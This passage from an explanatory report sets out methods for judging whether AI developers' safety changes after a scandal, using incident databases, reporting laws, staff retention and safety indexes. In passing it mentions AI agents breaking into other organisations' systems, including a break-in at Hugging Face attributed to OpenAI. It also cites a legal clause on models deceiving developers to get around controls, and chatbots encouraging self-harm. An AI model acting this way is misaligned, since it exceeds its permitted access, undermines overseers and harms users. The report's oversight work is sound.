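| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No; anonymised summaries from 2027 |
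| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models; providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" for the models | No duty to publish |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Severe safety incidents | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, are the easiest sources to use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

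Those totals differ largely because they were compiled differently. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of one event can become a new entry. It also includes general stories about a type of harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed general stories and duplicates, three individual cases remained. A scandal that stays in the news for months, as OpenAI's did in 2026, could easily produce several entries for one break-in.

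People edit AIID's entries, so it has fewer duplicates, but it relies heavily on a small group of contributors. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent in 84 percent of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors read about an incident in the news and then submit the article. If a few of them start following one company closely after a scandal, that company's incident count will rise.

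AIID also sometimes groups related events that other repositories may list separately. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a single product can generate many entries and treats its totals as counts of reported incidents, not of distinct failures.

### When the press looks harder at one company

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' financial filings, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's owner. But the incident databases it uses draw on media coverage, which over-represents large English-speaking companies, and OpenAI also has a very large number of users. Its incident count is therefore weak evidence of whether its products are more dangerous than a rival's.

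Comparing each company with its own past removes some of this bias. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias affects both periods equally. But a scandal tends to change the bias. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents a quarter and the press reports five from each. After a scandal at the first, journalists investigate that company more closely and report 10 of its 20 incidents, while coverage of the second stays the same. The first company's entries double although its safety has not changed, and the second company's flat record makes the increase look even more like a real decline in safety.

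*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, to adjust for attention and separate changes in risk from surges in coverage. This helps when attention rises for an unrelated reason, such as a stock market listing. It works less well after a serious incident, because greater danger also makes people search more. The adjustment may remove part of a real increase in risk.

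A company's own incident figures don't depend on press coverage, but they do depend on how hard the company looks for incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic partly reflect how much each spends on detection, and that the criteria may change over time. A developer that doubles its monitoring budget may therefore look less safe than one that finds no incidents because it barely checks.

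### More use, more incidents

An incident count also rises when people use AI more. An investigator can account for this by replacing "incidents that occur" in the formula with the amount of use multiplied by incidents per use. Mengesha and colleagues call the amount of use "exposure", and their chatbot example shows how much it can matter.

Researchers estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The total rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while the number of harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60 percent to 33 percent. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Someone who relied on it would have seen a sixfold increase in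 the harm, even though a smaller share of conversations were harmful.

The estimate depends on applying OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and most of the figures on harmful responses come from OpenAI's own tests. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for rough uncertainty, their model gave only 59 percent weight to the conclusion that use had risen while harm per use had fallen. One of AIID's 12 entries was based on OpenAI's own statement about users who show signs of suicidal thinking, so the company raised the count by being open about the problem.

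For a developer's internal tests, exposure might be the number of hours that agents run with access to tools. If a company triples those hours after a scandal and has twice as many incidents, the number of incidents per hour has fallen by a third. But the people whose systems the agents break into still face twice as many break-ins, so both the rate and the total are worth reporting.

### What the reporting laws will reveal

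Reports required by law should depend less on press interest, but the thresholds for reporting are high. SB 53 counts harm from a catastrophic risk as a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is injured or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so only the deception clause might have required OpenAI to report it.

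The EU's rules are broader, but Mengesha and colleagues note that their definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. The reports also go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. The reports may be more useful for finding the causes of incidents than for counting them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that, under the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reports were to include the chain of events behind each serious incident and a root cause analysis.

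None of the three laws required an official incident total before the end of 2026. California's first summary is due in 2027, the year New York's law takes effect. For 2026, an investigator therefore has to rely on the databases, the press and what companies chose to disclose. California's summaries won't help much in studying a single company, because they will be anonymous and combine information from several developers.

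Organizations don't always report incidents, even when the law requires it. In a companion study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that of 94 recorded harm events, hospitals were required to report 15 to outside authorities and had reported five. There are far fewer AI developers than hospitals, and they attract more scrutiny, so they may comply better. But an outside authority usually can't tell when a company has failed to report a test that only the company observed.

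*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report near misses, as well as actual harm, to governments, independent experts and each other. Developers would receive information from the others only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to take part. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommended a system for reporting harm that occurs after a model's release, partly because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every bad outcome.

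### Measures less distorted by publicity

#### Days from occurrence to disclosure

A company that becomes more open should disclose incidents sooner, whether it has many or few. The delay is more informative when split into the time before the company noticed the incident and the time it then stayed silent. OpenAI's incidents involving RubyGems and the German wiki would both count as late disclosures, but by insiders' accounts only the RubyGems delay came from slow detection.

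Recent incidents can make disclosure look faster than it is. In December, an investigator can know about a January incident that took ten months to come out, but not about a November incident that will take just as long. To compare older and newer incidents fairly, the investigator can count only disclosures made within 180 days of the incident and leave out incidents less than 180 days old.

A company can also worsen its average reporting delay by being honest about old incidents. Suppose it has disclosed ten incidents after 20 days each, and then searches its old logs and discloses five more from 200 days ago. The average delay rises from 20 to 80 days because the company looked harder. The median stays at 20, so it's usually the better figure to report. Each incident should also be counted in the period when it occurred, since otherwise the five old incidents will look like a result of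 the scandal that prompted the search.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses past reporting delays to estimate how many recent incidents are not yet known. If half of a company's incidents usually become known within a month, six known incidents from last month suggest a total of 12. But if a scandal has sped up disclosure so that three quarters now become known within a month, the correct estimate is eight, and the one based on the old delays is 50 percent too high.

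#### The share first revealed by outsiders

If Hugging Face, a journalist or a regulator reveals most of a developer's incidents, the company is either failing to notice them or keeping quiet. A fall in the share revealed by outsiders suggests that the company has started to disclose incidents itself. Incidents leaked by staff need a separate category, because the company had the information but didn't publish it. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare* (Järvinen, Suhonen and Wiisak, 2026) distinguishes routine incident reporting from whistleblowing, which it describes as a response to ordinary channels that seem unsafe or ineffective. More leaks can therefore mean that internal reporting has got worse.

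A company can lower the share of its incidents that outsiders reveal by publishing trivial ones. If outsiders revealed six of its ten incidents last year and six again this year, but the company also announced 16 minor ones this year, the share would fall from 60 percent to 27 percent. The share can also fall because the company has cut off outsiders' access, or rise because more reporters are investigating. Counting only serious incidents removes the effect of the trivial ones but not of the extra reporters.

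#### The share of near misses

Near misses are easier to ignore than harm, so their share of reports should rise when staff become more candid. In the English hospital data, 70 percent of reported incidents caused no harm. According to *Quantifying Automation Risk*, aviation has a mature confidential system for such reports, while practices in healthcare AI and content moderation are less standardised.

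This measure works best with a company's internal log. Kolt and colleagues observed in 2024 that public databases did not track near misses. AIID's editorial guide now includes "near harm" events, but journalists seldom hear about them. The OECD's hazards are a poor substitute because they include warnings about what AI might do.

The share can also change for reasons unrelated to candour. It rises if harm falls while near-miss reports stay level, and it depends on who files the reports. Howell and colleagues found that pharmacies were especially likely to report incidents without harm, while clinicians had about three times the odds of other staff of reporting a death. If a developer hires 20 people to test its models, they may report many more near misses even if other staff are no more willing to speak up than before.

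#### Counts at a fixed level of severity

An investigator can set a severity threshold in advance and count only the incidents above it, such as unauthorised entries into another organisation's systems. Serious incidents are harder to conceal, so their reporting rate should be higher and change less after a scandal. If that rate stays close to 100 percent, the count is a fairly good guide to how many serious incidents occur.

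There will be few serious incidents, so chance will have a large effect on the count. A company that averages four serious incidents a year will have two or fewer in about one year out of four, even if its safety practices never change. A fall from four to two after a scandal is therefore weak evidence that the company has become safer.

Publicity can also affect which events people blame on AI. After the first widely reported lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide, other families may look through old conversations and recognise a similar pattern. The count of serious AI incidents then rises because deaths that were already known are newly connected to AI.

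Finally, someone has to decide how severe each incident was. In the English system this was the person making the report, whose judgement could change after a scandal. A safer method is to have independent coders rate every incident on the same written scale, using descriptions that omit the date and the company's name.

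## Measuring staff departures and retention

Departures are easier to observe than incidents, because most people who leave a frontier developer soon have a new employer and a public profile that mentions it. But a count of departures means little until the investigator compares it with the number of people who could have left. The exit rate does this directly:

exit rate = exits ÷ person-months at risk

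A person-month is one person working at the company for one month. Suppose a safety team starts January with 30 people, six leave over the next six months and nobody joins. If the team averages 27 members over that period, its exit rate is six departures divided by 162 person-months, or 3.7 percent per month. Someone who joined in June would add only one month to the denominator, so the measure still works when a company is hiring fast.

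The retention rate is the share of a fixed group who remain after a set period. In the same team, 24 of the original 30 members remain after six months, so the six-month retention rate is 80 percent. Later recruits don't affect the rate.

A survival curve shows the share of staff still employed after each length of time, and it can include people who joined recently. Suppose 100 people join a company and 10 leave in their first year. Of the 90 who stay, 30 joined too recently to have finished a second year, and 12 of the other 60 leave during their second year. The curve is at 90 percent after one year and 72 percent after two (90 percent times the 80 percent of those 60 who stayed). Counting 22 departures out of 100 would give 78 percent retention, which is too high because 30 people haven't yet had a full second year in which to leave. This correction matters for young companies. Semafor's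 *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that the short histories of Anthropic and OpenAI make their retention hard to assess.

To study a scandal, the investigator can list everyone who worked at the company the day before it and start the clock there.

### What headcounts and lists of resignations leave out

In March 2026, OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI to double workforce, highlights growing demand for enterprise AI talent* (2026). To reach that target, it would need to hire 4,000 people if 500 left in that time, or 5,500 if 2,000 left. The final headcount would be the same, but in the second case the company would lose the experience of four times as many people.

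OpenAI grew from roughly 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 by the following September, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*. Meanwhile, its long-term safety staff were leaving. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit the company that April, estimated that only about 16 remained of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, more powerful AI, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*. New recruits can replace departing staff within weeks, but they won't remember which tests failed last year or who argued for repeating them.

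Average tenure makes turnover at a fast-growing company look higher than it is. Yu's *Careers at OpenAI* puts the average at around 16 months for the company's US employees. But a company that doubled in size every year and never lost anyone would have an average tenure of about 17 months, because half its staff would have joined within the past year.

A list of well-known resignations can't give a departure rate, because it doesn't show how many people worked at the company or for how long. In February 2026, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the same week. Three such exits in a month would be alarming in a team of 15 but ordinary in a department of 600. A list can also grow just because people who leave have become more likely to speak publicly about it.

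### Where the data comes from

Professional profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, cover more people than other sources and let an investigator follow a fixed group over time. Their main weakness is that people update them late, so the most recent months nearly always appear to have few departures. Investigators can reduce this problem by saving copies of the profiles at regular intervals and leaving out about the last six months. Many researchers and engineers are also listed only as "members of technical staff", which doesn't show whether they work on safety, and hardly anyone gives a reason for leaving.

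Profile data can also be badly wrong when a data company matches people to the wrong employer. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* (2025) reports 464 employees in December 2025, while Yu, using data from a competitor, Live Data Technologies, reports more than 4,000 by March 2026. Revelio Labs also shows headcount falling in 2024, although it roughly doubled that year. Its public page probably covers only profiles linked to one of OpenAI's legal entities.

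Author lists on papers identify a research team more reliably, and nobody can rewrite them after a scandal. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, found that 13 of the 29 people named on the paper about AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, had since left. But papers appear months after the work, and many engineers never publish. Company policy can also delay publication. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on some papers, so a researcher could publish nothing for half a year while still working there.

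Companies have the best records, including who worked on what and what people said in exit interviews, but they mostly announce only headcounts and hiring plans. Public explanations of individual exits, whether from the company or the person leaving, are often incomplete. In July 2026 Lilian Weng said she was leaving the start-up Thinking Machines because being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused role. Days later she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Both accounts can be true, but a researcher classifying her departure from her statement alone would have recorded a health problem and missed the move to another developer.

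Former employees and the journalists who interview them can often say who really worked on safety. But they rely on memory, and someone who quit in protest may not count neutrally. Rounding also matters when a team is small. If Kokotajlo's "about 30" could mean 28 to 32 and his "about 16" could mean 14 to 18, the share lost was anywhere from 36 to 56 percent. He also told Goldman that after OpenAI dissolved its main team for long-term safety, some of those who remained had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Someone counting more strictly might have treated them as lost. Kokotajlo also could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving.

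### Published figures

The most often quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. It estimated from LinkedIn profiles that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. The Meta figure covers the whole company because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

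The estimates cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2025) described them as people "hired over the last two years", a different group whose two-year retention nobody could yet have known. The 2021 to early 2023 group was probably small at Anthropic, which had only 85 employees at the start of 2023 (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*). With 85 people, the 95 percent confidence interval around 80 percent retention would run from about 70 to 87 percent, so Anthropic's lead over DeepMind could easily be due to chance.

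SignalFire's figures can't show how staff reacted to events in 2026, although the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer was still repeating the figures in the middle of that year. The next edition, SignalFire (2026), has no new retention rate for individual AI developers.

Sherwood News tracked departures from OpenAI in a group fixed in advance, the employees who signed an open letter supporting Sam Altman after the board fired him in November 2023. Nearly all the staff signed it. Live Data Technologies looked up the 702 signatories and found that only 41 (6 percent) had left by September 2024. Staff who distrusted Altman were presumably less likely to sign, and several of the best-known people who left had not. But there were only about 68 non-signers. If they had all left too, OpenAI would have lost only 14 percent of its staff, assuming the profiles Live Data Technologies checked were up to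 date.

The published figures cover different lengths of time, so they are easier to compare as monthly exit rates. The conversions below are approximate and assume people left at a steady pace.

| Group | Published figure | Exit rate per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-term safety staff, January to August 2024 | About 14 of 30 left | 8% | Goldman |
| Signatories of the OpenAI letter, November 2023 to September 2024 | 41 of 702 left | 0.6% | Sherwood News |
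| OpenAI recruits, 2021 to early 2023 | 67% stayed two years | 1.7% | SignalFire |
| Google DeepMind recruits, same years | 78% stayed two years | 1.0% | SignalFire |
| Anthropic recruits, same years | 80% stayed two years | 0.9% | SignalFire |
| AlphaFold2 authors, 2021 to August 2026 | 13 of 29 left | 1.0% | Nolan |

The AlphaFold2 team lost a little under half its members over five years, while OpenAI's safety staff lost a similar share in about eight months. By any of these estimates, OpenAI's safety staff left at several times the rate of the company's other employees. Some of that gap may be a selection effect, since a safety team that nobody was leaving would not have made the news.

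Zeki Data's figures from August 2026 are the newest. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Zeki Data tracks 20,900 people at 10 companies using public information and warns that it may be missing some people.

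The ratio of hires to exits depends on how fast a company hires as well as how often people leave. If two companies each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year, but one hires 200 and the other hires 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20 even though their researchers are equally likely to leave. Zeki Data's growth figures allow a rough correction. OpenAI's research and engineering staff have grown by about 97 percent a year and Anthropic's by 152 percent. If both grew at those rates in 2025, OpenAI lost about 21 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and Anthropic lost about seven. DeepMind's falling ratio could also reflect slower hiring as well as more departures.

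### Who counts as having left

Suppose a safety team of 50 loses 12 people in a year. Five resign to join a rival developer, two resign to work at universities, three move to a product team at the same company and two lose their jobs. The team's departure rate is 24 percent, or 18 percent if internal moves are excluded. Counting only resignations gives 14 percent, and counting only people who resigned and left frontier development gives 4 percent.

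The first figure is the one to use for judging whether the team can still do its work. The 14 percent figure is better for judging whether staff are leaving over a scandal, although some people resign because they expect to be fired. Dismissals need a separate count. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, it lost their experience just as if they had quit, but their dismissals don't show whether they wanted to stay.

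Measuring attrition across all staff gives larger and steadier numbers, but it can hide what happens to safety staff and reflect changes unrelated to them. SignalFire's 2026 report found attrition of about 9 percent among engineers and 13 percent among sales and design staff at 12 large technology companies. If those rates held at an AI developer where sales and design staff grew from one fifth of the workforce to one half, and the rest were engineers, overall attrition would rise from 9.8 to 11 percent without anyone becoming more likely to leave.

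Where departing staff go matters because a researcher who moves to a rival can still make AI safer there. Zeki Data found that 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Yu reports that most people leaving OpenAI go to smaller start-ups, venture capital firms or universities.

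### Other reasons to leave

Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, which presents itself as the more safety-focused company, may not reflect concerns about OpenAI's safety. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. But the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor, though DeepMind had neither a boardroom crisis nor a public dispute over exit agreements. SignalFire partly attributed the pattern to Anthropic being "the hot new startup".

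Developers pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn the right to keep them over months or years, and people often wait for a vesting date before they resign. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. Vesting conditions and staged limits on selling will determine when its staff can cash out, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried about keeping employees committed to the company's mission. If a safety scandal breaks just before one of those limits ends, the departures that follow may have little to do with it.

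Pay offers can raise or lower the exit rate. Rivals such as Meta have used them to lure researchers, while OpenAI has fended off recruiters with faster vesting for new employees and retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Reorganisations also affect departures. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. One former engineer said colleagues who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) reports similarly mixed reasons at OpenAI, where some people left after disagreements about safety and others after cancelled projects, illness or a better opportunity.

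An investigator should therefore put vesting dates, share sales, large pay offers and reorganisations on a calendar before looking at departures. Comparing people who have been at the company for the same length of time also helps, since they are more likely to face the same vesting dates.

People also leave in groups. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, and three well-known colleagues left to launch one start-up, so their four exits may reflect a single decision. Even when people decide separately, a team that averages five exits a year will by chance have eight or more in about one year out of eight. Group departures make such years more common, so a jump in exits after a scandal is weaker evidence of the scandal's effect than it would be if everyone decided separately.

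### When retention rises for a bad reason

A company can keep its staff by making it expensive to leave. Fortune reported in 2025 that AI companies were holding on to researchers with very high pay and strict noncompete agreements, which restrict working for a rival. OpenAI's former exit agreements also made leaving more expensive by putting vested shares at risk.

Suppose 10 percent of a safety team want to leave in a normal year and all of them do. A scandal raises the share to 30 percent, but the company also introduces a penalty for leaving so severe that only one in five of those who want to leave do. Exits fall to 6 percent and retention rises from 90 to 94 percent. Nearly a quarter of the team now stay against their wishes, and if the company can also take their shares for speaking out, they have good reason to keep quiet. If the company later drops the penalty and many of them resign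 within a few months, the earlier retention was probably due to the penalty rather than contentment.

Retention can also recover because the unhappiest people have already gone. Suppose 15 members of a 40-person team are so worried that each has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any month, while the other 25 each have a 1 percent chance. The team's exit rate starts at 4.4 percent per month. A year later, if the company has changed nothing and hired nobody, the rate will have fallen to about 2.4 percent, because only about four of the worried members remain. An investigator may be able to detect this by comparing the exit rates of people who had raised safety concerns with those of colleagues who had not.

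## Measuring changes in safety practice

An investigator can express incident reporting and staff retention as rates, but safety practice has no natural unit. If a developer tests its models for longer but monitors its agents less, there is no standard way to weigh one change against the other. Outsiders also can't see most safety work. They mainly see documents, which range from a chief executive's statements of good intentions to an auditor's findings.

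### A ladder of evidence

One way to handle this is to rank the evidence on a ladder, where a higher step means the company is less likely to have changed only its words. The last column applies the ladder to OpenAI's internal whistleblowing system as it stood in mid-2026.

| Step | What would prove it | OpenAI's whistleblowing system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement | A dated post, interview or testimony | Yes |
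| 2. Written policy | A dated text with rules, deadlines and people responsible | Yes, public since October 2024 and revised in January 2026 |
| 3. Budget or team | An organisation chart, a contract or a budget line | Partly: an outside provider runs one reporting channel |
| 4. Practice described in detail | An account of what the company did, when, how often and with what outcome | Nothing public |
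| 5. Practice checked by outsiders | A signed report by someone who chose what to inspect | Nothing public |
| 6. Measured result | Figures from before and after for whatever the practice was meant to change | Nothing public |

Most of these entries come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It rates whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points. OpenAI, which published its policy after a public row over its exit agreements, got full marks for confirming receipt of a report within seven days, but only 3 for having an impartial person or department to receive reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* explains that impartiality matters because OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

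The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for tracking whether its system works and zero for independent certification. But the institute gives zero wherever it finds no information, so OpenAI may keep excellent records that it doesn't publish. An investigator should therefore code each step as present, absent or unknown. For the top step, the investigator could use a measure from the institute's notes on good practice: an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Repeating the survey every year would show whether a new policy had made staff less afraid.

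Companies don't always complete the ladder's steps in order. Google has no public whistleblowing policy for its AI staff, but it described its system to the institute in a survey and scored 5.6 overall, slightly above OpenAI's 5.4. A team may also follow a practice for years before anyone writes a policy about it. Each step therefore needs its own date. Only evidence from step four upwards should count as a change in practice, because steps one and two cover promises and step three covers resources.

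### The Publish Your Policies campaign

In July 2025 the whistleblower support group AIWI and more than 20 other organisations called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The launch post, *Call on AI Companies*, covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. All six said they had internal channels, but only OpenAI had published its policy. On its campaign page, *AI Companies*, AIWI asks for two levels of openness. Level 1 is publishing the full policy, which is step two of the ladder. Level 2 is publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company. This evidence would reach step four, or step five if an outside auditor produced it.

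Anthropic is the only one of the other five to have published its policy since. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to do so, and the Future of Life Institute found the policy online by June 2026. The number of companies with a published policy had thus risen from one to two of the six in just under a year. Google and Meta described parts of their systems in the institute's summer 2026 survey, as xAI had in the winter 2025 survey. Mistral had said only that it had a policy and an anonymous channel. None of the six had reached Level 2.

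The campaign may have influenced Anthropic, but the company had other reasons to publish. It had supported California's SB 53, whose rule on anonymous internal channels was about to take effect. That rule doesn't require a published policy, however. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that he was pleased Anthropic had acted without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. Another company, which he didn't name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a new procedure for reporting AI risks. The procedure's scope closely follows the wording of SB 53, which suggests that the law influenced it more than the campaign did.

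A company can also publish a whistleblowing policy and still treat whistleblowers badly. The institute gave Meta's policy 4.7 out of 10, not far behind the leaders, but its reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. An investigator should record the policy and the company's treatment of whistleblowers separately, because an average of the two wouldn't accurately describe either.

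### A policy that moved in both directions

A safety framework is a developer's document stating which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with one to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. It also provided for outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

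An investigator should code this as two changes. At step two, the pause commitment became weaker and the provision for outside review became stronger. The change to outside review can reach step five once a reviewer has published findings, but the rule alone doesn't prove that anyone has checked anything. The two changes shouldn't be treated as cancelling out, because even if a reviewer tells Anthropic that a model is too dangerous, the company no longer promises to pause.

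How much was lost depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise when a rival was about to overtake it. If not, version 3.0 mostly brought the policy closer to what the company would have done anyway. But employees can also hold a company to a firm public promise, and rivals can match it. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's overall grade nevertheless stayed at C+ and its framework still got the best grade of any company, so someone who followed only the grades would have missed the change.

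OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause commitments. If most developers were already weakening their commitments before a scandal, one that kept its commitments afterwards might be doing better than it would have without the scandal. Written pledges are also a poor guide to what companies do under pressure. For example, OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 even though it had loosened its pledge.

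### What the indexes measure

Several groups score AI companies regularly, so an investigator doesn't have to code everything by hand. The broadest series is the AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3 on 37 indicators. The grades follow the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0, and a company's overall score is the average of its six area grades.

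| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score | Safety framework | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | 5.6 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | 4.7 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | 1.0 |

OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. (The report's text gives it a C+ in one place.) Assuming five reviewers grade each area, if two of them had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C+ in a single area, its overall score would have risen by about 0.03 and its grade would have been the same as in winter. The numerical scores are therefore safer to use than the letters, though small changes in either mean little.

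The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it doesn't publish individual reviewers' grades or fixed weights for the indicators. The evidence for this edition ends about six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, so the summer grades can serve only as a baseline for that event.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower, awarding up to 100 points for information that companies disclose about their main models, from training data to whether they have a whistleblower protection policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 across 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Meta fell from 60 to 31, OpenAI lost 14 points, Google lost six and Anthropic lost five. xAI scored 14 in its first year in the index. A company could score well by fully describing poor safety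 practices, so the index measures openness and is only indirect evidence about safety.

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks, and last updated its ratings in July 2026. Its criteria cover how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable limits and reduces them, and who inside the company is in charge. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence when grading frameworks, although its own reviewers choose the grades. Because of this overlap, low ratings from both are weaker confirmation than low ratings from two separate investigations would be.

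The institute's comparison of frameworks is useful for its details as well as its grades. Five of the nine companies had published a framework. Few frameworks set numerical limits, and OpenAI's allows the company's leaders to override its Safety Advisory Group. An investigator can check each new version for these features without relying on an overall impression.

### When the questionnaire changes

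Suppose a company scores 60 out of 100 on an index, earning 45 points on 70 of the questions and 15 on the other 30. For the next edition, the researchers replace those 30 questions with harder ones. The company again earns 45 points on the 70 old questions but only five on the new ones, so its score falls to 50 even though it has changed nothing.

The transparency index's methods have changed since 2023, when the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Much of that year's improvement was therefore real, but the index had prompted it. In 2025 the researchers substantially revised the 100 indicators for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) mentions this change when comparing the averages. That year, six of the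 13 companies, including Anthropic, didn't prepare their own reports, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. Companies that do prepare reports tend to score considerably higher.

The mix of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new in 2025, and all four scored in the bottom half. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall from 58.

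Some of the decline was real. Stanford HAI notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released the documents for Gemini 2.5 late. The best evidence comes from comparing answers to the same question, because a change in the questionnaire cannot explain a difference between them. Wan and colleagues give the example of AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

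The AI Safety Index has changed less between editions. The summer 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. The review panel also gained a member. Because reviewers grade whole areas, not single indicators, outsiders can't recalculate the scores to exclude the two new indicators. But both are in the Current Harms area, so an investigator can compare the averages of the other five areas across the two editions.

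Changes in who answers the survey are harder to correct for. xAI answered for the winter edition but not for the summer one, in which its grade fell to F. Its failing grade for current harms followed reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale, so its failure to answer is far from the whole explanation. A refusal to answer is evidence about a company's openness, but not evidence that its testing or monitoring got worse.

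### What archives can add

An index published once or twice a year is too coarse for most questions about a single scandal. Old copies of company documents, many of them in public web archives, can date changes more closely. However, an archive shows only when a page was saved, not when it was changed. If a pledge appears in a copy from January 10 but not in one from March 3, the company removed it between those dates. If a scandal broke in the same period, the copies can't show whether the removal came before or after it.

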